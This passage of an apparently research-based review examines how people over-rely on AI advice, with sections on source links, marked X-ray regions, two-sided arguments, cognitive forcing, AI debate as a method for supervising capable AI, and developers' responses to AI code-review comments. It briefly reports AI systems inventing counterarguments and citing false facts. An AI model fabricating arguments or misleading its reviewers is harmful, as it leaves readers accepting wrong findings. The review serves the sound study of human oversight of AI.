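Links to sources are the most familiar kind of checkable evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases. Across both parts of the study, there were 11 cases in which people reached a correct answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of them they had checked a source.

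The main experiment had 308 participants in the United States. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. An AI called Theta answered each question first and was right half of the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation of up to 180 words, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

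| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. When people saw only the answer, d′ was negative because the questions were misleading, so people found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones. Sources raised d′ by about half a unit and hardly changed the criterion c. Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

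Each rate is based on 308 judgements, so differences of less than about six or seven points could be due to chance. The explanation's effect on correct answers and the sources' effect on wrong ones are both larger than that. The 4.6-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers with an explanation could be due to chance, although it agrees with much earlier research. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, close to the rate for an answer with neither. AI reviewers' comments usually combine the two, so their explanations may also make readers more likely to accept wrong findings.

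Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.6 when people opened a source and about zero when they didn't. People chose whether to open sources, so some of the difference may reflect who they were or which questions they doubted.

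People who opened a source still gave Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time. The links led to whole web pages, where the relevant sentence could be hard to find, and people who opened one spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 for those who didn't. Links also made people more confident in their answers, including when they had accepted a wrong one. Several participants wrote that having sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers that had no sources. Readers can therefore take evidence as a sign of quality without examining it.

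Kim and colleagues found that all the sources in this experiment were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate, so a reader who opened a source cited for a wrong answer had a good chance of finding the right one. They also cite earlier work in which AI search engines gave inaccurate sources and ChatGPT invented medical references. If an AI picks sources that support its mistake, or makes them up, links could increase over-reliance among people who don't open them, and possibly among some who do.

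Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were supposed to support. The one for the question about Brazil answered "yes" and then gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million, a ratio of about half. People accepted the wrong answer in 69.7% of these cases, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so some of the gap may come from the questions themselves. Still, many people accepted an answer that they could have refuted by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph.

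### Marked regions in medical images

Radiology offers the most evidence on explanations that show a reader where to look. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists who received only the names of suspected problems had to locate and describe them in the image themselves. Receiving the AI's full written reasoning saved them substantial time, although they still confirmed every finding.

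Marking a region helps readers inspect the evidence faster, but it doesn't guarantee that they will judge it better. In an American experiment published in 2024, 220 physicians each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was correct for six and wrong for two. One group saw *local* explanations, boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supported the suggested diagnosis. The other group saw *global* explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical image of the suggested condition to illustrate how the AI made decisions in general.

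| AI advice | Correct diagnoses, local | Correct diagnoses, global |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly, although there were too few such cases to rule out a modest difference. Physicians with boxes also spent less time on the advice and accepted it faster, whether or not it was right. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it didn't test whether boxes are better than a diagnosis alone.

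The study also included 88 physicians who were not radiologists. When the advice was correct, boxes helped these physicians only if the AI's stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists only if it was low. High-confidence boxes fit more tightly around the problem, so the non-specialists may have responded to the tighter box, the number beside it or both.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) compared boxes with plain labels. Five radiologists read the same 90 X-rays on four occasions, looking for signs of lung cancer that would need a follow-up scan. The AI's label was deliberately wrong for 12 of the images.

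| Radiologists' errors where the AI was wrong | No AI | Label only | Label and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, when the AI's label was "normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Needless follow-ups, when the AI's label was "abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

Checking the boxes cannot directly explain the drop in missed cancers, because a box appeared only when the label was "abnormal", and the images in question had none. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for these. When a wrong label did come with a box, needless follow-ups fell by only 5.5 points, which was not significant. The session with boxes always came last, and the figures for missed cancers come from only four images.

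A reader can confirm everything in a written explanation and still accept a wrong diagnosis. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, chest X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Text explanations caused significant over-reliance on the advice. Adding a heat map of the image regions that influenced the AI reduced this over-reliance, and the combination was the most useful display overall.

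Three radiologists separately rated how factually accurate each explanation was. Accurate explanations of wrong advice misled people into agreeing with it. This is possible because the AI can describe a shadow on the lung correctly but attribute it to the wrong disease.

More detailed reasoning did not clearly solve this problem in a later experiment. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 101 American radiologists, who were given 20 cases each, with advice from GPT-4 or none. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

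Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists being better able to spot the AI's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the short output. GPT-4 itself was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), which accounts for some of the advantage. The benefit remained significant after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared in an analysis of only the cases where every format was equally right or wrong.

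A third group saw a list of five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, each with a short justification. They followed the top suggestion in 80.0% of the cases where both it and its explanation were wrong. The researchers suspect that a list of five seems complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth possibility. So a longer explanation can make an error harder to notice, even for specialists.

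Physicians' preferences are again a poor guide to what helps them diagnose correctly. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. Participants rated a box with a written report best for clarity, completeness, speed and practical use. But about half of them trusted false diagnoses across the formats, and with that format 32% of the resulting diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies from across medicine on how explanations affect performance. Five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse.

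### What different kinds of evidence establish

Boxes on X-rays disappoint partly because the reader still has to interpret what is inside them. Other evidence settles more of the question, and some of it requires no judgement from the reader at all. But every kind leaves something open:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation with its location | These words appear in this place | Whether they are true, and whether they support the finding in context |
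| Marked region of an image | Where the supposed problem is | Whether there is a problem there, and whether there are others elsewhere |
| Failing test | The program does not give the expected result for this input | Whether the expectation is right, and whether the input occurs in practice |
| Reproducible exploit | An attack works on this version in this setup | Whether real attackers would have the access it needs, and how much damage they could do |
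| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement and assumptions match what people care about |

A quotation is easiest to check when it contains the decisive words. Fok and Weld give the example of Einstein's birthplace. A sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm settles the question, whereas a link to a long biography leaves the reader to search. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that quoting the sentence in the comment would reach many readers who never click a link, although the experiment did not test this. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source before anyone sees the finding. Quotations work poorly for claims that something is missing, such as a claim that a paper never states its sample size. The author can refute that claim by quoting one sentence, but confirming it requires reading the whole paper.

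Marked regions also don't let a reader check how several findings were combined into a conclusion. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* looked at AI systems that judge how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let physicians verify individual lesions, but not how the system combined them into a stage. Similarly, an AI reviewer could mark five weaknesses in a grant proposal, and the applicant could confirm all five without knowing whether they justify rejection.

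A failing test is a short program that runs the code under review and gets a different result from the one expected. If an AI reviewer reports that a function crashes when it receives an empty list, the test calls the function with an empty list, and anyone can run it to see the crash. The test doesn't show whether the list can ever be empty, so the developer has to work that out from the rest of the program. The expected result can also be wrong. In the earlier example of the renamed notification, a test that looks for the old name would fail after the change, but this would show only that the name is different, not that Codex Cloud depends on the old one.

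The same AI usually writes both the finding and the test, so both can contain the same mistaken belief. A badly written test may also fail whatever the code does. Rerunning the test after the proposed fix is a useful control. If the test fails before the fix and passes afterwards, it at least responds to the change. A reader who can't program can see this result, but it doesn't prove the fix is good, because the fix could handle that one input and leave the general fault in place.

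An exploit is the equivalent for security holes: a set of instructions or a program that carries out the attack. It has to be reproducible to count as evidence. Curl's maintainers could have dismissed the report of an invented crash at once if they had required a script that reproduced it. Running an unknown exploit safely requires an isolated machine, so this check is easy for a security team but not for most other people. A script that crashes a program demonstrates a bug, but not necessarily a vulnerability. Most of the bugs in Anthropic's scan of curl were not vulnerabilities, and identifying the ones that were took knowledge of how people use curl.

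A failed test or a working exploit proves that a fault exists, but however many tests pass, another input could still fail. A machine-checked proof can cover every input. The author writes the claim and the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. The reader doesn't have to follow the argument, but someone still has to read the claim. Suppose an AI proves that a sorting function always returns a list in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list also satisfies that claim, so a useful claim must add that the output contains the same items as the input. Proofs are especially valuable for reviews that report no problems, because a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs. It can do so only for properties that someone has stated precisely, which is much easier for a sorting function than for the merits of a scientific paper.

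## Arguments on both sides, and judging before seeing the AI's view

Many findings come without a failing test or a proof, and readers often ignore evidence that they could check. Some researchers have therefore tried to change how people reach a decision, by making them consider the other side or think before they see the AI's answer. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed research on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to make their decisions more accurate. They think designers would gain more by getting users to engage with a recommendation and verify it. Experiments on four kinds of design only partly support that advice.

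### One finding in five versions

Suppose a paper claims that a phone app improves sleep. Forty people with insomnia used the app for a month, and by the end they slept 25 minutes longer a night. An AI reviewer reports that the evidence does not support the claim. A one-sided comment might read:

> The study does not show that the app improves sleep. It had no comparison group, so the participants might have slept longer anyway. People tend to join such studies when their insomnia is at its worst, and it then eases by itself.

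A two-sided comment would keep that text as the case for the finding and add a case against it:

> The participants had slept badly for six years on average, and their sleep did not change in the two weeks before they received the app.

The finding still holds despite this objection, because people who expect to sleep better may do so whatever the app does. But the objection weakens the reason given in the one-sided comment, and a reader with no training in statistics can see that.

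The same finding could reach the reader in three other ways. In a *decide-first* design, the reader sees the claim and the study's methods and records a judgement before seeing the AI's finding. The reader may then revise that judgement. In a *partial explanation*, the AI says that the study had no comparison group and leaves the reader to work out why that matters. In a *debate*, one AI argues that the evidence supports the claim and another argues that it does not. After they reply to each other for a few rounds, the reader picks a side without having seen an AI verdict.

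### Arguments for and against a claim

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of two-sided explanations. In it, 80 people, 16 per group, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Half of the claims were true. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly. One group saw its verdict with an explanation, another saw ten Wikipedia passages, and a third saw both. Another group saw one ChatGPT argument that the claim was true and one that it was false.

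| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy rates, counting agreement with ChatGPT's verdict as acceptance even where people did not see it.

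Si and colleagues conclude that arguments on both sides reduce over-reliance, though people do somewhat worse when the AI is right. People told right verdicts from wrong ones equally well with one argument or two (measured by d′), and the second argument only made them less inclined to agree with ChatGPT (measured by the criterion). At ChatGPT's actual accuracy, they lost about 11 points on the claims it got right and gained about 5 on the claims it got wrong. Two-sided arguments would have been better overall only if ChatGPT had been right less than 60% of the time, or if accepting a wrong verdict did about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Palod and colleagues' two-sided condition also changed the criterion much more than d′.

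The comparison is flawed because the two-sided group did not see ChatGPT's verdict. Some of the drop in agreement must come from that, and the experiment can't show how much. An AI reviewer that gave both sides of a finding would still report the finding.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two-sided arguments on people who could also question the AI. The 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone first recorded a probability for each of the two possible answers. Half then read an AI's arguments for both answers, and everyone chatted with the AI for as long as they liked before giving a final probability. The AI had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

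People who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer. Their average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in that answer to 74%, compared with 83% in the other group. They also did better on the questions the AI had got wrong, and not noticeably worse on the rest. This result is more encouraging than Si and colleagues', but it comes from an exploratory analysis. The planned test found no significant benefit to overall accuracy, which ended at 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have scored 75%.

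### Doubt about things that are certain

A model that has to argue against a true claim may have to make something up. One claim in Si and colleagues' experiment was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons, both of which are true. ChatGPT argued against the claim by citing proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had been there. It then said that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13".

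A careful reader will reject that argument, but other invented arguments are harder to detect. Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT simply repeated the wrong ranking in its supporting argument, and some participants believed it.

The weakness of a forced argument can also be a clue, as the hypothetical objections were in the exam experiment. People said that both arguments led to the same answer in about 27% of the reasons they gave for their judgements. Sometimes ChatGPT agreed that a claim was true in the text that was supposed to refute it. This clue depends on the model being bad at arguing for falsehoods, so it may be much weaker with today's models.

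A reviewer could avoid inventing doubt by giving an objection only when it has found one, and otherwise stating that it looked and found none. It could also take the objection from a second system that actually disagrees. *Dissenting Explanations* reports an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews. Showing them a conflicting prediction with its own explanation reduced over-reliance without lowering overall accuracy. This approach is possible because models with similar overall accuracy can disagree about individual cases. If two good models agree about a finding, the reader sees no objection, rather than one invented to fill a space in the layout.

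### Making people think first

Doctors used *cognitive forcing functions* before AI researchers did. These are interruptions at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis or a request to rule out an alternative. The theory is that people make most decisions by quick rules of thumb, such as "this system is usually right", and need a prompt to examine a particular case.

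Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the method to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for their flavour and carbohydrates. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

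They tried three forcing designs. In one, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they chose for themselves, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. The ordinary displays gave the suggestion and explanation at once, in one case with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

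| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing groups must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with 72% for people with the ordinary displays. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing may have worked by making the task harder, which in their theory gives people more reason to use an explanation.

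The study also measured *need for cognition*, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more. On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised that group's share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. The other group's share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved almost equally at picking the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the other. The advantage for people who enjoy effortful thinking therefore appears mainly on the harder part of the task.

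Over-reliance can also differ between forcing designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people look for errors in an AI's plan for a piece of writing and in the resulting draft. People missed errors least often with a design called Assumptions and most often with one called WhatIf, the only significant difference in over-reliance between the designs. People who scored higher on AOT, presumably a scale of actively open-minded thinking, were less accurate, though one would expect the opposite if these designs simply rewarded thoughtful readers.

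### Why a first judgement may not be enough

The AI's view can still influence people who record their own answer first. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. They gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a third. They knew the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its actual accuracy was 75%.

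After the research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among the later recruits, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. People may have become surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they confirmed a fact it had mentioned. Someone checking an AI reviewer's finding could make the same mistake by confirming that a quotation is accurate and then accepting the criticism based on it.

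Another possible explanation is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong are ones where the most accessible online sources are misleading, so even a researcher who hadn't seen its answer would drift towards the wrong one. Ten people who did the research without an AI answer averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw one. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the AI's answer did harm.

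GPT-4 also gave half of the main group a list of questions to research, to help them test its answer. The list did not help (73% correct with it, 74% without). Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful to a non-expert. An AI reviewer that tells readers how to check its findings may therefore send them in unhelpful directions.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which reported that people who chatted with an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. In the reanalysis, conversations about factual questions were shorter when the final answer was correct, averaging 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6 when it was wrong. The gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 against 5.8. On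 questions about a long text, length made no difference.

People may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. That strategy is more accurate than either the person or the model alone as long as each can answer questions the other can't, but it stops working as models become able to answer nearly everything their users can. The reanalysis does not prove that people did this, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. But it removes much of the reason to think that the improvement came from cross-examination.

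Judging first can also make people stick to their own mistakes. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets were reluctant to give up wrong first answers, although the data can't show whether recording an answer caused the reluctance. An AI reviewer also can't ask for a judgement on a particular passage without pointing to it, which already tells the reader that the AI suspects a problem there.

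### Explanations with a part left out

A partial explanation is a gentler way to make readers think, because it gives them the answer and some of the reasoning but leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each person received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

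Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations and performed better. The paper also argues that researchers should test explanations at different levels of difficulty, which many studies neglect, because someone who finds a task hard may be unable to fill a gap in the explanation that someone who finds it easy can fill quickly.

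These results suggest that a reviewer shouldn't hide evidence to make people think. In both tasks, a reader can easily check a suggestion, for instance by adding up the lengths along a path, but a partial explanation omits some of the information needed for the check. Leaving out part of the explanation might work better for persuasive prose that readers can't check, but neither task tested that.

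### Two AIs before a human judge

Debate began as a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The hope is that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument will recognise it when an opponent as capable as the arguer points it out. The largest recent experiment with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), involved 507 people across several versions.

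Each person chose which of two statements about a technology was true, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people held a false belief about the wider topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never worked. People then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which defended opposite statements in at most 100 words a turn. After reading it, they chose again. A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser, which defended either the true statement or the false one.

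| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

The numbers of people who switched are calculated from the published percentages. With a single adviser, people abandoned right answers about as readily as wrong ones and became much more confident. After a debate, they were over three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. This is evidence that the debate helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which most of the other designs failed to do.

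But the debate group started well below the other group, and its final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably higher than the other group's 48.8%, or than guessing. An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), similarly found that debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points, to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points.

Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining the judgments of several people. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a vote weighted by confidence. These votes were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Live discussion among judges did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. A team deciding on a serious finding might therefore do better to collect separate verdicts than to talk until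 everyone feels sure.

The single adviser in these experiments was a weak comparison for debate. Carro and colleagues' adviser argued for whichever statement it was given, whereas an AI reviewer reports what it has concluded and is usually right much more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues argue that debate should be compared with an AI that defends the answer it prefers. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which debate or a similar method had beaten that baseline. Accepting every finding from a reviewer with 80% precision would score higher than the judges did in either debate experiment, though their questions were different. The case for debate is stronger when nobody knows the reviewer's precision, or when there is reason to suspect that the reviewer is misleading people.

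### What the extra thinking costs

All of these designs take time. A debate in Carro and colleagues' format can be up to 600 words long, so debates on 15 findings could give the reader up to 9,000 words. A 30-second wait before each finding would add seven and a half minutes.

The benefit can be small when most findings are right. Suppose a review has 12 correct findings and 3 wrong ones, and the rates from the meal experiment carry over. Forcing would then prevent one wrong acceptance in roughly every two reviews and lose a correct finding slightly more often. That isn't worthwhile for comments on variable names, but it may be for a recommendation to reject a paper or delete a database, where accepting a wrong finding does far more harm than a delay.

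The evidence that people dislike these designs is weaker than Buçinca and colleagues' summary suggests. On a five-point scale, their participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, and the difference was not significant. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong.

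However, a developer who had to wait 30 seconds for every comment would probably turn the feature off, which paid participants can't do. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in over-reliance or in ratings. The experiment was too small to show that they work equally well, but it gives no reason to prefer the compulsory wait to a button that reveals the finding when the reader is ready.

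## What makes software developers act on AI review comments

The participants in those experiments had to respond to every item, but working developers can ignore an AI reviewer's comment, argue with it or dismiss it unread. GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code, records what happened. Researchers have used these records to study tens of thousands of comments. They have learned a good deal about which comments developers act on, but much less about whether the comments were right.

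### How often developers act

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments that three AI agents left on pull requests in 341 Python projects. Each comment opens a discussion thread, which the pull request's author, a reviewer or a maintainer can mark as resolved. They marked 72.9% of the threads from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from OpenAI's Codex.

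These rates are a poor guide to which tool is best, partly because the tools comment on different things. Copilot often suggests better documentation or another way to write something, while 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex were about functional defects, where the code does something wrong or fails to do something it should. Across all three tools, developers acted on about 67% of comments about functional defects and 74% of comments about design, documentation and style. Cursor's rate is close to 67%, so its subject matter may explain most of its gap with Copilot. Codex's rate is lower than Cursor's.

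The share of comments that developers act on is lower under stricter definitions of acting on one. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined reviews by the AI tool CodeRabbit and counted one as accepted only if it led to a new commit, pull request or ticket. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the code later changed as the comment had asked. They used language models to compare each comment with the final version of its file, covering 4,486 comments from four AI tools and 1,166 from people in the same projects.

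| Reviewer | What counted as acting on a comment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 54.8% |
| CodeRabbit | A new commit, pull request or ticket followed | 36.4% |
| Four older AI tools | The code changed as the comment had asked | 0.9% to 19.2% |
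| Human reviewers in the same projects | The code changed as the comment had asked | 60.0% |

The four older tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their rates are weak evidence about current reviewers. The two that attached comments to particular lines had higher rates (6.5% and 19.2%) than the two that reviewed a whole file at once (0.9% and 4.2%). Many of the tools' comments also contained nothing to act on. Of the most popular tool's comments, 40% made no suggestion or one too general to follow.

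### Ready-made fixes

On GitHub, a reviewer can attach replacement code that the author can apply directly. In Cynthia and colleagues' statistical model, the presence of such code was the strongest predictor of whether developers acted on a comment. The researchers counted a comment as acted on if a person resolved it or replied that they had fixed the problem.

| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio |
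|---|---|
| Includes an inline fix | 1.62 |
| Cites a rule | 1.14 |
| States a benefit of the change | 1.09 |
| Points to an example | 1.08 |
| Length, per unit on a logarithmic scale | 0.93 |
| Contains any explanation | 0.59 |

The odds here are the number of comments developers acted on for each one they did not. Developers acted on 64.6% of comments without an inline fix, which is odds of 1.82. Multiplying these odds by 1.62 gives 2.95, or 74.7%, close to the 75.5% observed for comments with a fix. Comment length has a much smaller effect. If the scale uses natural logarithms, doubling a comment's length lowers the odds by about 5% (which would reduce a 70% chance of action to 69%), or by about 10% for functional defects.

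The fix may not account for the whole difference. Fixes are easiest for an AI reviewer to write when the problem is small and confined to a few lines, and developers would probably deal with many such problems anyway. The advantage appears both for functional defects (74.4% against 61.3%) and for design, documentation and style (76.1% against 67.0%), so the broad type of comment does not fully explain it. But each group still contains both easy and hard problems.

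Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that developers acted on 23.2% of the older tools' specific suggestions when more than half of the comment was code, and on 4.2% when it contained none. For human comments, the figures were 89.9% and 71.2%. Since the pattern also holds for human comments, code probably helps by making a suggestion easier to follow, not by making an AI more convincing.

An inline fix saves the developer the work of writing the change, but not the work of checking whether it is needed. The fix can also be wrong even when the concern behind it is reasonable. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a developer wrote a test for a function that reduces the number of points in a data series. An AI reviewer suggested checking that the first and last timestamps stayed exactly the same. The developer refused and eventually pointed out that rounding would make such a check fail. The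 reviewer then proposed a version that allowed a small difference, and the developer adopted it. The developer would have added a faulty test by applying the first suggestion with one click, and would have missed a useful one by dismissing the comment.

Requiring a fix with every comment could also cause more false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models frequently judged correct code to be wrong, and warns that elaborate prompts can make them even more critical.

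### Why the result for explanations is misleading

The odds ratio of 0.59 is weak evidence that explaining a comment makes developers less likely to act on it, because the comparison behind it is badly unbalanced. Only 653 comments, about 1% of the total, had no explanation, and 89% of those concerned surface matters such as documentation, layout and naming. A comment like "Fix the spelling of 'recieve'" needs no explanation, and nearly every developer will act on it. Developers acted on 83.7% of the unexplained comments and about 70% of the rest, which included all the difficult ones.

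Explanations had no apparent negative effect in comments about functional defects, where they might matter most. However, only 16 of these comments lacked an explanation, and developers acted on 12 of them. This sample is far too small to show what effect explanations have. For the other comments, the odds ratio was 0.58, but the model still did not account for the difference between correcting a misspelled word and reorganising a file.

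The ratios for rules, benefits and examples are multiplied by the ratio for having any explanation. A comment that cites a rule therefore has a combined ratio of 0.59 × 1.14, or about 0.67, compared with an otherwise similar comment that explains nothing. Citing a rule seems slightly better than other kinds of explanation, such as describing what might go wrong, but the model does not show that it is better than giving no reason.

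Together, all these features predict barely better than chance, with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.58. Cynthia and colleagues suggest that the project's context or the reviewer's authority may matter more. Copilot wrote most of the comments, and the same features predicted little for Cursor and Codex. To find out what explanations do, researchers would have to show some developers a comment with its explanation and others the same comment without it.

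### Resolved comments and correct comments

A resolved thread on GitHub could count as a success even if the AI comment was wrong, because developers can resolve a thread for any reason. They may have fixed a real bug, changed correct code on bad advice, or just wanted to clear the page before merging. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. One described AI comments that looked plausible but made no sense, and said people introduced problems by changing the code to match them.

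The resolution rate therefore doesn't measure an AI reviewer's precision, and neither does OpenAI's figure for how often authors changed their code. Suppose 80% of a reviewer's comments are correct, and developers resolve 76% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The overall rate would be 72.8%, almost the same as Copilot's. A reviewer that was right only 55% of the time would have about the same rate if developers resolved 85% of its correct comments and 58% of its wrong ones.

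An unresolved comment may also have been right, and the developer may have acted on it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved threads in which a developer had replied, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment but never marked the thread as resolved. Developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments. Nobody knows how many of the others they rejected and how many they never read.

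### Why developers leave comments unresolved

The replies do at least give reasons. Besides the 114 acceptances, four threads fitted no category, and the remaining 352 divided as follows:

| Response to the comment | Threads |
|---|---|
| The code is like this on purpose | 112 |
| The comment is incorrect | 67 |
| The developer disagrees with the comment or questions it | 39 |
| The issue needs more discussion | 36 |
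| The developer hands the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| The suggestion can wait | 25 |
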